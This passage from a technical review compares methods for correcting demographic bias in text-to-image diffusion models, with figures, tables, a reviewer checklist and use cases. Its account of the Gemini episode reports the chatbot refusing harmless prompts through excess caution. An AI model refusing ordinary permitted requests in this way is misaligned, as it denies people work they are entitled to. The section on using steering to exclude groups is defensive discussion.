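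A correction meant for images of people can also change images without people. On captions without people, the Fréchet inception distance between corrected and uncorrected images was 21.66 for Interpret Diffusion's race correction, 4.12 for Shen and colleagues' retrained model and 0.13 for Entanglement-Free Attention. The simplest remedy is to apply the correction only when the prompt calls for a person.

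### Overriding a group the user named

Someone who asks for "a photo of a male nurse" should get a man. Gaintseva and colleagues tested such prompts for eight occupations, with 300 images per prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the requested man 99% of the time without steering. With Fair Diffusion, it produced the requested man only 47% of the time, but the requested woman 91% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that Fair Diffusion turns men into women more easily than the reverse. The failures were more even on Stable Diffusion 2, which produced the requested man in about 77% of images and the requested woman in about 73%.

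These figures come from the developers of a rival method, and some are odd. Only 29% of the images for "a male pilot" showed men. If Fair Diffusion had randomly pushed toward men and women equally often, at least half should have shown men, so the tested setup probably pushed toward women too often. Fair Diffusion was also evidently active on prompts that already specified a gender, which an exception in its lookup table would have prevented.

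EquiSteer makes this exception automatically. Like Entanglement-Free Attention, it works in the layers that connect text to image patches. At the first step, it measures how strongly the values in one of those layers point in the "male" or "female" direction. It skips the correction if either measurement exceeds a threshold set halfway between the averages for neutral and gendered prompts. Without this check, EquiSteer drew a man in roughly 73% of images when the prompt requested one, and a woman in 89% when the prompt requested one. The check raised both figures above 99%.

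The gate turns the correction on or off for the whole image. In "a male doctor and a nurse", the word "male" may therefore switch off the correction for the nurse too. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that the gate sometimes leaves the correction off for neutral prompts or on for gendered ones.

Their test didn't include a plain negative prompt. Under the log-odds rule, the negative prompt "man" could override even the prompt "a male nurse" unless nearly every image generated without guidance showed a man. It is safer to search each prompt for words that name a group and leave the negative prompt empty when one appears.

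### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *google says it got it wrong over its ai imagery* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when asked for football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical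 setting, should produce an accurate picture.

The episode involved adding diversity, not negative prompts, and Raghavan doesn't describe the tuning in technical detail. But negative conditioning could fail in the same way. Applying "White person" as a negative prompt to every request would change images of Vikings as well as images of software engineers.

A gate like EquiSteer's may not prevent this, because "a Viking" doesn't name a race. The model may associate Vikings and chief executives equally strongly with White people. The first association reflects history and the second is a skew worth correcting, but nothing in the model's internal values distinguishes them, so the software needs information from outside the image model.

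In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 756 fact-checked cases to measure how much historical accuracy a model loses when a prompt asks for diversity. They also tested a remedy in which a language model first recalls or looks up the gender and racial makeup of the historical group being depicted, and the software then adds those facts to the prompt. They report that this significantly improved accuracy while preserving diversity.

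Google brought back images of people in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with English-language users of its paid plans. According to Quartz, product director Dave Citron said that Google had made technical improvements and had better evaluation sets, adversarial testing and "clear product principles". Google's *New in Gemini* told users that they "remain in control of the creative process" and could ask for changes to an image. Neither statement explains what now determines whether Gemini shows a range of people for a given request.

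### Using the same control to exclude people

Someone can use negative conditioning to remove a minority group from a generator's images by entering "woman" instead of "man" as the negative prompt, or by setting Fair Diffusion's probability of steering toward women to zero. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Fair Diffusion, warns that the method "faces the dual-use dilemma" because a malicious user could amplify a model's bias and reduce its diversity, and calls for ways to detect such use.

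A target can easily concentrate the images on one group. When Nizam and Davis asked for 80% Black people in high-status jobs as a stress test, the darkest of the six skin types made up 43 of 50 images, and the two next-darkest types disappeared. Someone could use the same setting to exclude dark-skinned people, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge the risk that users will enforce "exclusionary preferences".

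The added danger is limited, because the prompt "a photo of a white male scientist" excludes everyone else without any steering. However, steering makes the exclusion easier to hide. An advertising agency could submit neutral prompts, keep an exclusionary negative prompt in its settings, and show a client only the neutral wording.

To deter people from using steering to exclude a demographic group, a provider can record the steering instructions alongside the prompts, show those instructions to whoever commissions the images, and investigate accounts that repeatedly remove the same group from neutral requests. It shouldn't ban targets of 0% outright, because some images may reasonably exclude a group. A leaflet about prostate cancer, for example, may show only men. None of these measures restrains people who run an open model on their own computers.

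### Stereotypes within a balanced set

Counting how many people of each group appear in images doesn't measure whether they are portrayed stereotypically. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues found that ordinary prompts produced stereotypes whether or not they mentioned a group. Neither users' requests for counter-stereotypes nor a provider's safeguards prevented this. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a study of gender in AI-generated pictures of occupations, cites research on Stable Diffusion in which stereotypes also persisted despite mitigation.

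Newer evidence suggests that a correction can strengthen some stereotypes while weakening others. Nizam and Davis ran Fair Diffusion on 30 occupations and measured how far the shares of light, medium and dark skin were from an equal split, using squared gaps. The overall average fell from 0.129 to 0.086. But for low-status jobs such as janitor and farm worker, it rose from 0.087 to 0.170, because the model already drew many dark-skinned people in those jobs and the steering added more.

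The same problem extends to objects. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) audits demographic bias in the objects that image generators draw. Corrections written into the prompt narrowed the differences between groups, but sometimes seemed to replace them with a new fixed default instead of variety. A small gap between groups therefore doesn't show that the images are varied, since a model that drew the same silver car for everyone would have no gap.

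To check for such stereotypes, a reviewer could take 50 men and 50 women from a balanced set of images of scientists and record whether each person is handling equipment, watching someone else or posing for the camera. Suppose 30 of the men and 10 of the women are handling equipment. That 40-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance, even though the set has equal numbers of men and women. The reviewer should choose the categories before looking at the images, and a second person should label a sample independently.

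### People whom the labels leave out

The usual count of men and women omits non-binary people, and adding a third description to the steering doesn't solve this. Friedrich and colleagues report that non-binary instructions led to "fragile behavior". Even if steering produced androgynous faces, FairFace would label each one as a man or a woman, so the score couldn't be used to tell whether the instruction had worked.

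A better classifier wouldn't fully solve this either. Gender identity isn't visible, so nobody can count the non-binary people in a set of portraits. A provider that insisted on a visible 2% would have to choose a particular haircut or style of dress to stand for the group, which would be another stereotype. A more sensible goal is for requests naming non-binary people to produce varied and respectful portraits, which non-binary reviewers can judge better than a classifier can.

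Broad labels can also leave out part of the group they describe. When Friedrich and colleagues steered the prompt "a photo of a happy couple" toward "homosexual" and "gay", most of the images showed two men. They needed the word "lesbian" to get two women. These were a few preliminary examples, but they show why a reviewer should check who appears under each label.

### When a combination is missing

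A set can be balanced by gender and by race while one combination is absent. Suppose a provider generates 100 images of doctors and gets these results:

| | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 15 | 0 | 17 | 18 | 50 |
| Men | 10 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

If half the doctors in a set of generated images are women and a quarter are Black, separate scores for gender and race would both be perfect, even if no image shows a Black woman. Scoring all eight combinations of gender and race against equal shares of 12.5% reveals the gap, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.22 nats instead of zero.

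Published results often don't show whether a method reduces bias across combinations of attributes. Gaintseva and colleagues steered gender, race, age and body type at the same time on SDXL. The average distance from equal shares fell from 0.381 to 0.012 for gender and from 0.192 to 0.047 for race. Age and body type improved less, to 0.158 and 0.162. The four attributes make 90 combinations, but each attribute was scored separately, so the results don't show whether the model drew, for example, older Black women with a heavy build.

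Park and colleagues avoid this weakness by treating each combination as its own group. Across the 16 combinations of two genders, four races and two age groups, their method reduced the imbalance from 0.45 to 0.05 on simple prompts and from 0.46 to 0.08 on prompts with a setting. With 160 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.04 by chance, so 0.05 is close to the best score they could measure.

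Even such a low score doesn't guarantee that every combination appears. The score depends on the largest gap between any combination's share and the target of 6.25% for 16 combinations. A score of 0.08 allows a gap of 7.5 points, so older Black women could be missing altogether. Reviewers should therefore ask for the count of the rarest combination as well as the score.

These checks also need enough images. If 6.25% of a model's images overall show older Black women, a set of 50 will contain none about 4% of the time, while a set of 100 will almost always contain at least one. Measuring 90 demographic combinations is much harder because even 1,000 images would contain only about 11 of each. It is better to choose in advance a few combinations that matter for the intended use.

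### Culture and disability

Changing the people in an image doesn't make the rest of it less culturally narrow. Bianchi and colleagues found that images generated from prompts for ordinary objects tended to reproduce American norms. A set of images with balanced skin tones could still show every family in an American suburb, eating the same breakfast.

This conflicts with the earlier advice to protect the background. Keeping the original house prevents a correction from giving Black men poorer homes, but it also gives everyone whichever house the model draws by default. The remedy is to vary the setting separately from race, so that each group appears in a range of homes. Labels such as "African" are too broad to help, because they cover many countries with different clothes and buildings.

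Disability is also hard to count, in this case because many disabilities aren't visible. A generator steered toward "disabled person" may just add a wheelchair. Gaintseva and colleagues tested whether EquiSteer's gate can recognize prompts that mention disability, but their balancing experiments covered gender, race, age, body type and eyeglasses. A reviewer can test portrayal with prompts such as "an architect who uses a wheelchair presenting a design" and check whether the architect is giving the presentation or watching someone else give it.

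A standard audit limited to gender, race and age would also have missed SDXL's bias in body type. Before steering, SDXL generated almost no heavy people in any of the eight occupations. EquiSteer raised their share to between 3% and 36%, depending on the occupation.

### Should providers correct images without telling users?

Providers can use negative conditioning to change the images users receive without telling them. People disagree about whether this is legitimate, even when they agree that the original images are skewed.

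The best argument for silent defaults is that a provider has to choose some default. An uncorrected model's proportions depend on scraped images, captions and the guidance scale, so they aren't neutral either. Raghavan defends variety by arguing that Gemini's users come from all over the world and probably don't want to see people of only one ethnicity. Many users never open a settings menu, so an optional correction would leave most images unchanged. Skewed images also often affect people who didn't request them or choose the settings, such as a girl who sees only male engineers in a textbook.

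Supporters of visible control accept much of this but object to the secrecy. Nizam and Davis argue that any target is a value judgment, so users should be able to see it, dispute it and compare it with the results. Friedrich and colleagues want to give users back some of the control held by the few organizations that can afford to train large models. Visible settings make errors easier to fix. A teacher who gets an implausible picture of a medieval army can switch off the correction instead of guessing why the prompt failed. The main drawback is that user control also makes it easier to exclude demographic groups from images.

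One argument against any intervention is that a user who types "a firefighter" hasn't asked the provider to decide what mix of people society should see. A few companies making that decision for millions of users would hold considerable cultural power, and users who want a woman can already ask for one. Correction can also hide biased associations that reappear in more complex prompts, while uncorrected images leave them visible. The Gemini episode suggests that a clumsy correction can be worse than none.

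Two parts of this last argument are weak. Models sometimes amplify skews in their training data, so uncorrected output isn't a faithful record of that data. And the provider has already shaped the model by choosing its data, default guidance scale and safety rules, so declining to correct a skew doesn't remove the provider's influence. The objection to concentrated power is stronger, especially when nobody outside the company can inspect the corrections.

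Secrecy is therefore the hardest part of a silent default to defend. Providers could easily add a short notice and an off switch, and most users would probably keep the default, so most of the benefit would remain. For general-purpose tools, a correction that is on by default, disclosed and easy to turn off seems most reasonable. It should not apply when the user names a group or the historical context determines which group to depict. Disclosure would let people outside the company join the debate over which proportions to use, though it wouldn't end the disagreement.

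### A checklist for reviewing a steered system

1. **Instructions:** Obtain the exact steering text, strength, target and list of exceptions. Check that users can find out that the correction exists and turn it off.
2. **Paired images:** Compare at least 100 steered images with unsteered ones from the same seeds. Cover the people and score the settings, then look separately at clothing, apparent age and signs of the occupation.
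3. **Named groups:** Run prompts such as "a male nurse" and "a Black teacher", and count how often the requested person appears. Include prompts that name a group for only one of two people.
4. **History:** Test scenes with a known demographic makeup, and watch for refusals as well as errors.
5. **No people:** Run prompts for landscapes, animals and objects. The correction should leave them almost unchanged.
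6. **Portrayal:** Within each group, record who leads, who assists and who merely poses. Check low-status jobs separately from high-status ones.
7. **Combinations:** Ask for the count of the rarest combination, and check that the sample was large enough to detect it.
8. **Omissions:** List the groups that the classifier can't label, and have people from those groups review images that name them.
9. **Misuse:** Try to remove a minority group with the available controls. Find out whether the provider would notice, and what it would do.

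## Choosing between negative conditioning and other corrections

Alternatives to negative conditioning change the prompt, its encoded form, the computation inside the network or the model's weights. The choice depends first on which of these the user can change.

### Which models accept a negative prompt

A negative prompt works only if the model subtracts a second noise prediction, the software lets the user choose the text used for that prediction, and the guidance scale is above 1. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and 3 meet these conditions at their usual scales of about 7.

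Few-step models such as SDXL-Lightning usually don't respond to negative prompts. Their developers train them to produce in a handful of steps what a slower model produces with guidance, so they normally run at a guidance scale of w = 1, where the negative prompt cancels out of the formula. Running at this scale also halves the number of noise predictions. Raising it would make the negative prompt work again, but it takes the model outside its intended settings and may spoil the images.

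FLUX.1 and Ideogram 4 also lack an obvious place for a negative prompt.

Users of commercial services such as GPT-Image-1 and Gemini can't reach the noise predictions at all. A negative prompt can work there only if the provider offers a field for one. Providers can add or withdraw such a field with any release, so it is worth checking the documentation for the exact model version and then running two quick tests:

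1. If the service allows fixed seeds, generate the same image with an empty negative prompt and with an unrelated word such as "purple". If the two images are identical, the model probably ignores the field.
2. Generate 50 images of "a headshot of a person" with "eyeglasses" as the negative prompt, and 50 without it. If glasses become more common, the service may be adding "without eyeglasses" to the main prompt, which tends to backfire.

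### Rewriting the prompt

Rewriting the prompt works on any model that accepts text. *KG-FairDiff* uses about 1,200 short statements, which cover stereotypes, their opposites and facts about non-Western cultures. For each prompt, the software retrieves the five statements closest in meaning, and GPT-4o uses them to write a new version. GPT-4o then scores that version for bias and inclusiveness. The software accepts it if the score is at least 0.75 and its similarity to the original is at least 0.80, and otherwise tries again, up to five times. If the user has named a group, GPT-4o is instructed to keep it.

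On Stable Diffusion, this rewriting shifted group shares far more than MinorityPrompt did. The results were mixed on commercial models, where users have few other options. When the images from all prompts were pooled, age became more balanced on GPT-Image-1, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but race became slightly less balanced on all three. (The results for a fourth commercial model, GPT-5-image, are identical to those for GPT-Image-1, which suggests a copying error.)

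One possible cause is that a rewritten prompt can name a single group. In one published example, the rewriter added "male" and "middle-aged" to a neutral prompt. Ten images from that prompt would all show middle-aged men, whatever the original skew was.

A simpler approach is to write one prompt per group and divide the images among the prompts. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) compared this with their own method in *FairImagen*, and it gave the most balanced results of everything they tested. They treat it as an upper bound because writing a prompt for every image takes a lot of work. But this objection is weak for simple prompts, because a program can easily fill in "a photo of a [group] [occupation]".

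### Changing the encoded prompt

FairImagen changes the text encoder's output. Its developers encode a small set of prompts that name groups, such as "a lady playing computer", and find the directions in which the groups differ. They then calculate a projection that removes most of those differences while keeping as much of the prompt's other meaning as possible. Because the projection can make people look androgynous, the software also adds some random variation along the group directions.

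Fu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 occupations, generating 12 images for each. In the table, a balance of 1 means that all groups appear equally often, and 0 means that only one group appears.

| Method | Gender balance | Race balance | Image quality, gender test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.574 |
| Adding an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.601 |
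| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.541 |
| One prompt per group | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.586 |

With only 12 images per occupation, a generator that picked men and women with equal probability would average about 0.77 for gender. DeepFace's labelling errors also lower the scores.

FairImagen did better on historical roles. It mostly drew men for "a middle ages blacksmith", while the separate prompts added women.

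Gaintseva and colleagues later tested FairImagen on SDXL and got less favorable results. The pooled images were 10.5 points from gender parity, but the average occupation was 38.2 points away, because opposite skews in different occupations cancelled out in the pooled figure.

Text Embedding Steering adjusts the encoded prompt during generation instead of once at the start. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, describe the following procedure for gender:

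1. Generate a quick preview from each seed, rank the previews by how male or female they look to CLIP, and assign half the seeds to each gender.
2. During steps 4 to 19 of 40, estimate the finished picture and use CLIP to compare it with "a male person" and "a female person".
3. Change the encoded prompt so that the next estimate moves toward the assigned description and away from the other, while still matching the occupation.

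This method uses the same pair of descriptions as Fair Diffusion but applies them to the encoded prompt instead of the noise prediction. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, an imbalance score based on group frequencies fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. However, each image took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2, and peak memory rose from 3.6 to 9.9 gigabytes.

The effect on image quality is less certain. With a different prompt wording, the Fréchet inception distance rose from 275 to 304 (a higher score is worse). But the uncorrected results in that test, labelled Stable Diffusion 2.1, are identical to those given elsewhere for version 1.5, so the comparison may mix two models.

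### Steering inside the network

EquiSteer changes the output of the cross-attention layers, which connect the text to patches of the image. Its developers first run 126 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach". The differences in each layer's output give a direction for each gender. For a neutral prompt, the software then picks a gender at random and does two things in every layer:

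1. It removes any part of the output that already lies along a gender direction.
2. It adds the chosen gender's direction, at the strength typical of prompts that name that gender.

The removal helps prevent ambiguity. Suppose a layer's output has a strength of 0.6 in the "middle-aged" direction and 0.1 in the "elderly" direction, and the two directions are at right angles. Adding 0.5 to "elderly" would leave both at 0.6, so the person's age could be ambiguous. Removing both components before adding 0.5 to "elderly" leaves 0 for "middle-aged" and 0.5 for "elderly".

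Suppression by removal also has a natural limit, because nothing is left to subtract once the strength reaches zero. A negative prompt has no such limit, so it can turn one skew into the opposite one.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding a direction without removing anything left the average occupation 16.5 points from gender parity. Removal lowered this to 9.5, and the gate that skips prompts naming a gender lowered it to 5.1. The last improvement is odd because the gate can only turn the correction off. It may have done so for some images in which the correction would have overshot.

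The result also depends on the prompt. On SDXL, EquiSteer came within 7.5 points of parity when the prompt used its developers' usual wording, but only within 18.0 points when it used FairImagen's wording, which asks for "a photo of a face".

### Setting proportions across a batch

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, steer a whole batch toward chosen proportions. The user describes the groups in short sentences, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". A small added network, called an adapter, reads the generator's internal values and predicts how closely each unfinished image will match each sentence.

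Suppose a batch has ten images and the target is 60% women. At each guided step, the software ranks the images by how female they are likely to look, then pushes the top six toward "woman" and the other four toward "man". Most images therefore move in the direction they were already heading, which should keep the changes small. With more than two groups, the software assigns images to the groups that fit them best overall while meeting every quota.

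The method can be set to any proportions, but its developers tested only equal shares. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, images of doctors ended 1 point from gender parity and those of firefighters 7 points, but images of nurses were still 21 points away and those of receptionists 27.

d'Audiffret and colleagues explain that guidance can only push toward images the model is able to produce, and that male nurses are rare in its output. That can't be the whole explanation, because EquiSteer got 43% men among nurses from the same generator. This particular push was probably too weak for such a strong default.

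Preparing the adapter took about 17 hours on one high-end graphics processor, including generating 50,000 training images. The same adapter then works for every attribute. However, its training prompts covered only "a person" and the four occupations used in the test, so the results may not hold for other occupations.

### Changing the weights

Shen and colleagues fine-tune the model, or train it further, to reduce bias. They generate a batch of images, use a classifier to estimate each face's group, and find the smallest set of changes that would give the target share of each group. Training then moves the faces toward their assigned groups, while penalties keep the rest of each picture close to the original. Training only five artificial tokens placed before the prompt reduced gender bias considerably.

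A fine-tuned model needs no extra computation per image, but changing the target requires training it again. The correction may also be limited to the attributes included in training. In one comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning brought the images close to gender parity but left the age skew almost unchanged.

Unified Concept Editing uses a formula to calculate new weights for the attention layers, so it needs no training run. It did little to reduce gender bias in the comparisons below, though in one of them it lowered the imbalance score for race from 0.54 to 0.44.

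### How paired conditioning did as a baseline

Three studies compared several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used different occupations, wording and labelling methods, so the gender results below are comparable only within a column. Lower values are better.

| Method | EquiSteer study, points from parity | Text Embedding Steering study, imbalance score | Debias Anything study, points from parity |
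|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.3 | 0.73 | 39.9 |
| Fair Diffusion | 16.7 | 0.79 | – |
| Unified Concept Editing | 40.0 | 0.78 | – |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 26.4 | 0.38 | 3.5 |
| The study's own method | 5.1 | 0.09 | 14.1 |

Fair Diffusion's paired conditioning more than halved the gap in the first study, but the Fair Diffusion figures are identical to those in the earlier Weak Guidance paper, so this result isn't new evidence. In the second study, paired conditioning slightly worsened the imbalance, except for race, where it produced a small improvement, from 0.54 to 0.50.

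The fine-tuned model did worse than Fair Diffusion in the first study and much better in the second, so anyone choosing between them should test both on their own prompts. None of the three tables includes a plain negative prompt such as "man", so they don't show how the simplest method compares.

### Costs and limits side by side

| Method | What it needs | Extra work | Control of group shares |
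|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | A working negative-prompt field | None | None; tends to reverse the skew |
| Fair Diffusion | Access to the noise predictions | Two more predictions per step | A probability for each group |
| *KG-FairDiff* | Text input only | Up to five rewrites per prompt | No direct setting |
| FairImagen | Access to the encoded prompt | One small calculation per prompt | No direct setting |
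| Text Embedding Steering | The encoded prompt and the model's gradients | About 11.7 times the total time | Quotas; main tests used equal shares |
| EquiSteer | Access to internal layers | Small, according to its developers | A probability for each group; tested with equal shares |
| Debias Anything | Internal layers, gradients and a trained adapter | Gradients on 21 of 30 steps | Quotas for each batch; tested with equal shares |
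| Fine-tuning | The weights and a group classifier | None after training | Fixed during training; a 75/25 age split worked |

Each quality figure in the next table shows the change from the same study's uncorrected model. Higher is better for CLIP scores and for FairImagen's quality score, and lower is better for the Fréchet inception distance (FID).

| Method | Prompts that name a group | Groups tested | Change in quality |
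|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | May override them | Two per attribute | No obvious loss on headshots |
| Fair Diffusion | Overrode "male" in about half the images | Three age groups | CLIP 26.42 to 26.03 |
| *KG-FairDiff* | Has instructions to keep them | Several races and ages | Little change in match to the prompt |
| FairImagen | Kept historical male roles mostly male | Five ethnic groups | Quality score 0.574 to 0.541 |
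| Text Embedding Steering | Not tested | Three races | CLIP 29.90 to 30.08 |
| EquiSteer | Skips them | Five races | CLIP 26.42 to 26.63 |
| Debias Anything | Not tested | Four races | FID 120.1 to 113.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Uses the altered weights for every prompt | Four races | CLIP 26.42 to 25.61 |

The CLIP scores for Fair Diffusion, EquiSteer and fine-tuning come from the same test of 30,000 captions, so they are comparable. In the Debias Anything study, fine-tuning raised the FID from 120.1 to 161.5, a much larger loss than its CLIP score suggests.

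### Three cases

A teacher who needs six pictures of scientists should explicitly ask for three women and three men, and vary age and ethnicity in the same way. This works on any service, costs nothing extra and gives exact proportions. Using "man" as a negative prompt would probably produce six women. A negative prompt is still useful for removing something without a convenient opposite, such as the glasses that seem to appear on every generated scientist.

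**A company that runs its own image service** receives requests one at a time, and many of the prompts already name a group. Batch quotas don't suit such requests, and an elevenfold increase in computing time would be too expensive. Fine-tuning is cheap to run but hard to adjust or switch off for one request. EquiSteer looks like the best first candidate because it works on single images and leaves most explicit prompts alone. The company would still need a separate rule for historical scenes, and it would need to do extra testing on prompts with several people because the gate treats the whole image alike.

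Fair Diffusion is a reasonable fallback if the company can't calibrate directions for each layer, provided it exempts prompts that name a group. A company that resells someone else's closed model can't use either method. It should instead assign groups in the prompt text and keep running totals of the results.

A researcher generating faces to train a classifier needs known numbers of each combination of gender, race and age, so one prompt per combination is the best starting point. They should then check a sample of the labels by hand and replace failed images. Negative prompts can help with details that appear too often in one group. If most of the older people wear glasses, for example, the researcher can put "eyeglasses" in the negative prompt for half of them.

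Debias Anything is well suited to face generators that accept no text. On one such model, it reduced the distance from gender parity from 18 points to under 1. But in the examples from that model, steering also made every face look straight at the camera, and an added diversity term only partly restored the variety. On another face model, strong steering toward equal numbers of faces with and without glasses increased the distance from gender parity from 7 points to 24. A classifier trained on such images could learn to associate glasses with one gender, so the researcher should count the combinations of gender and glasses before using the data.
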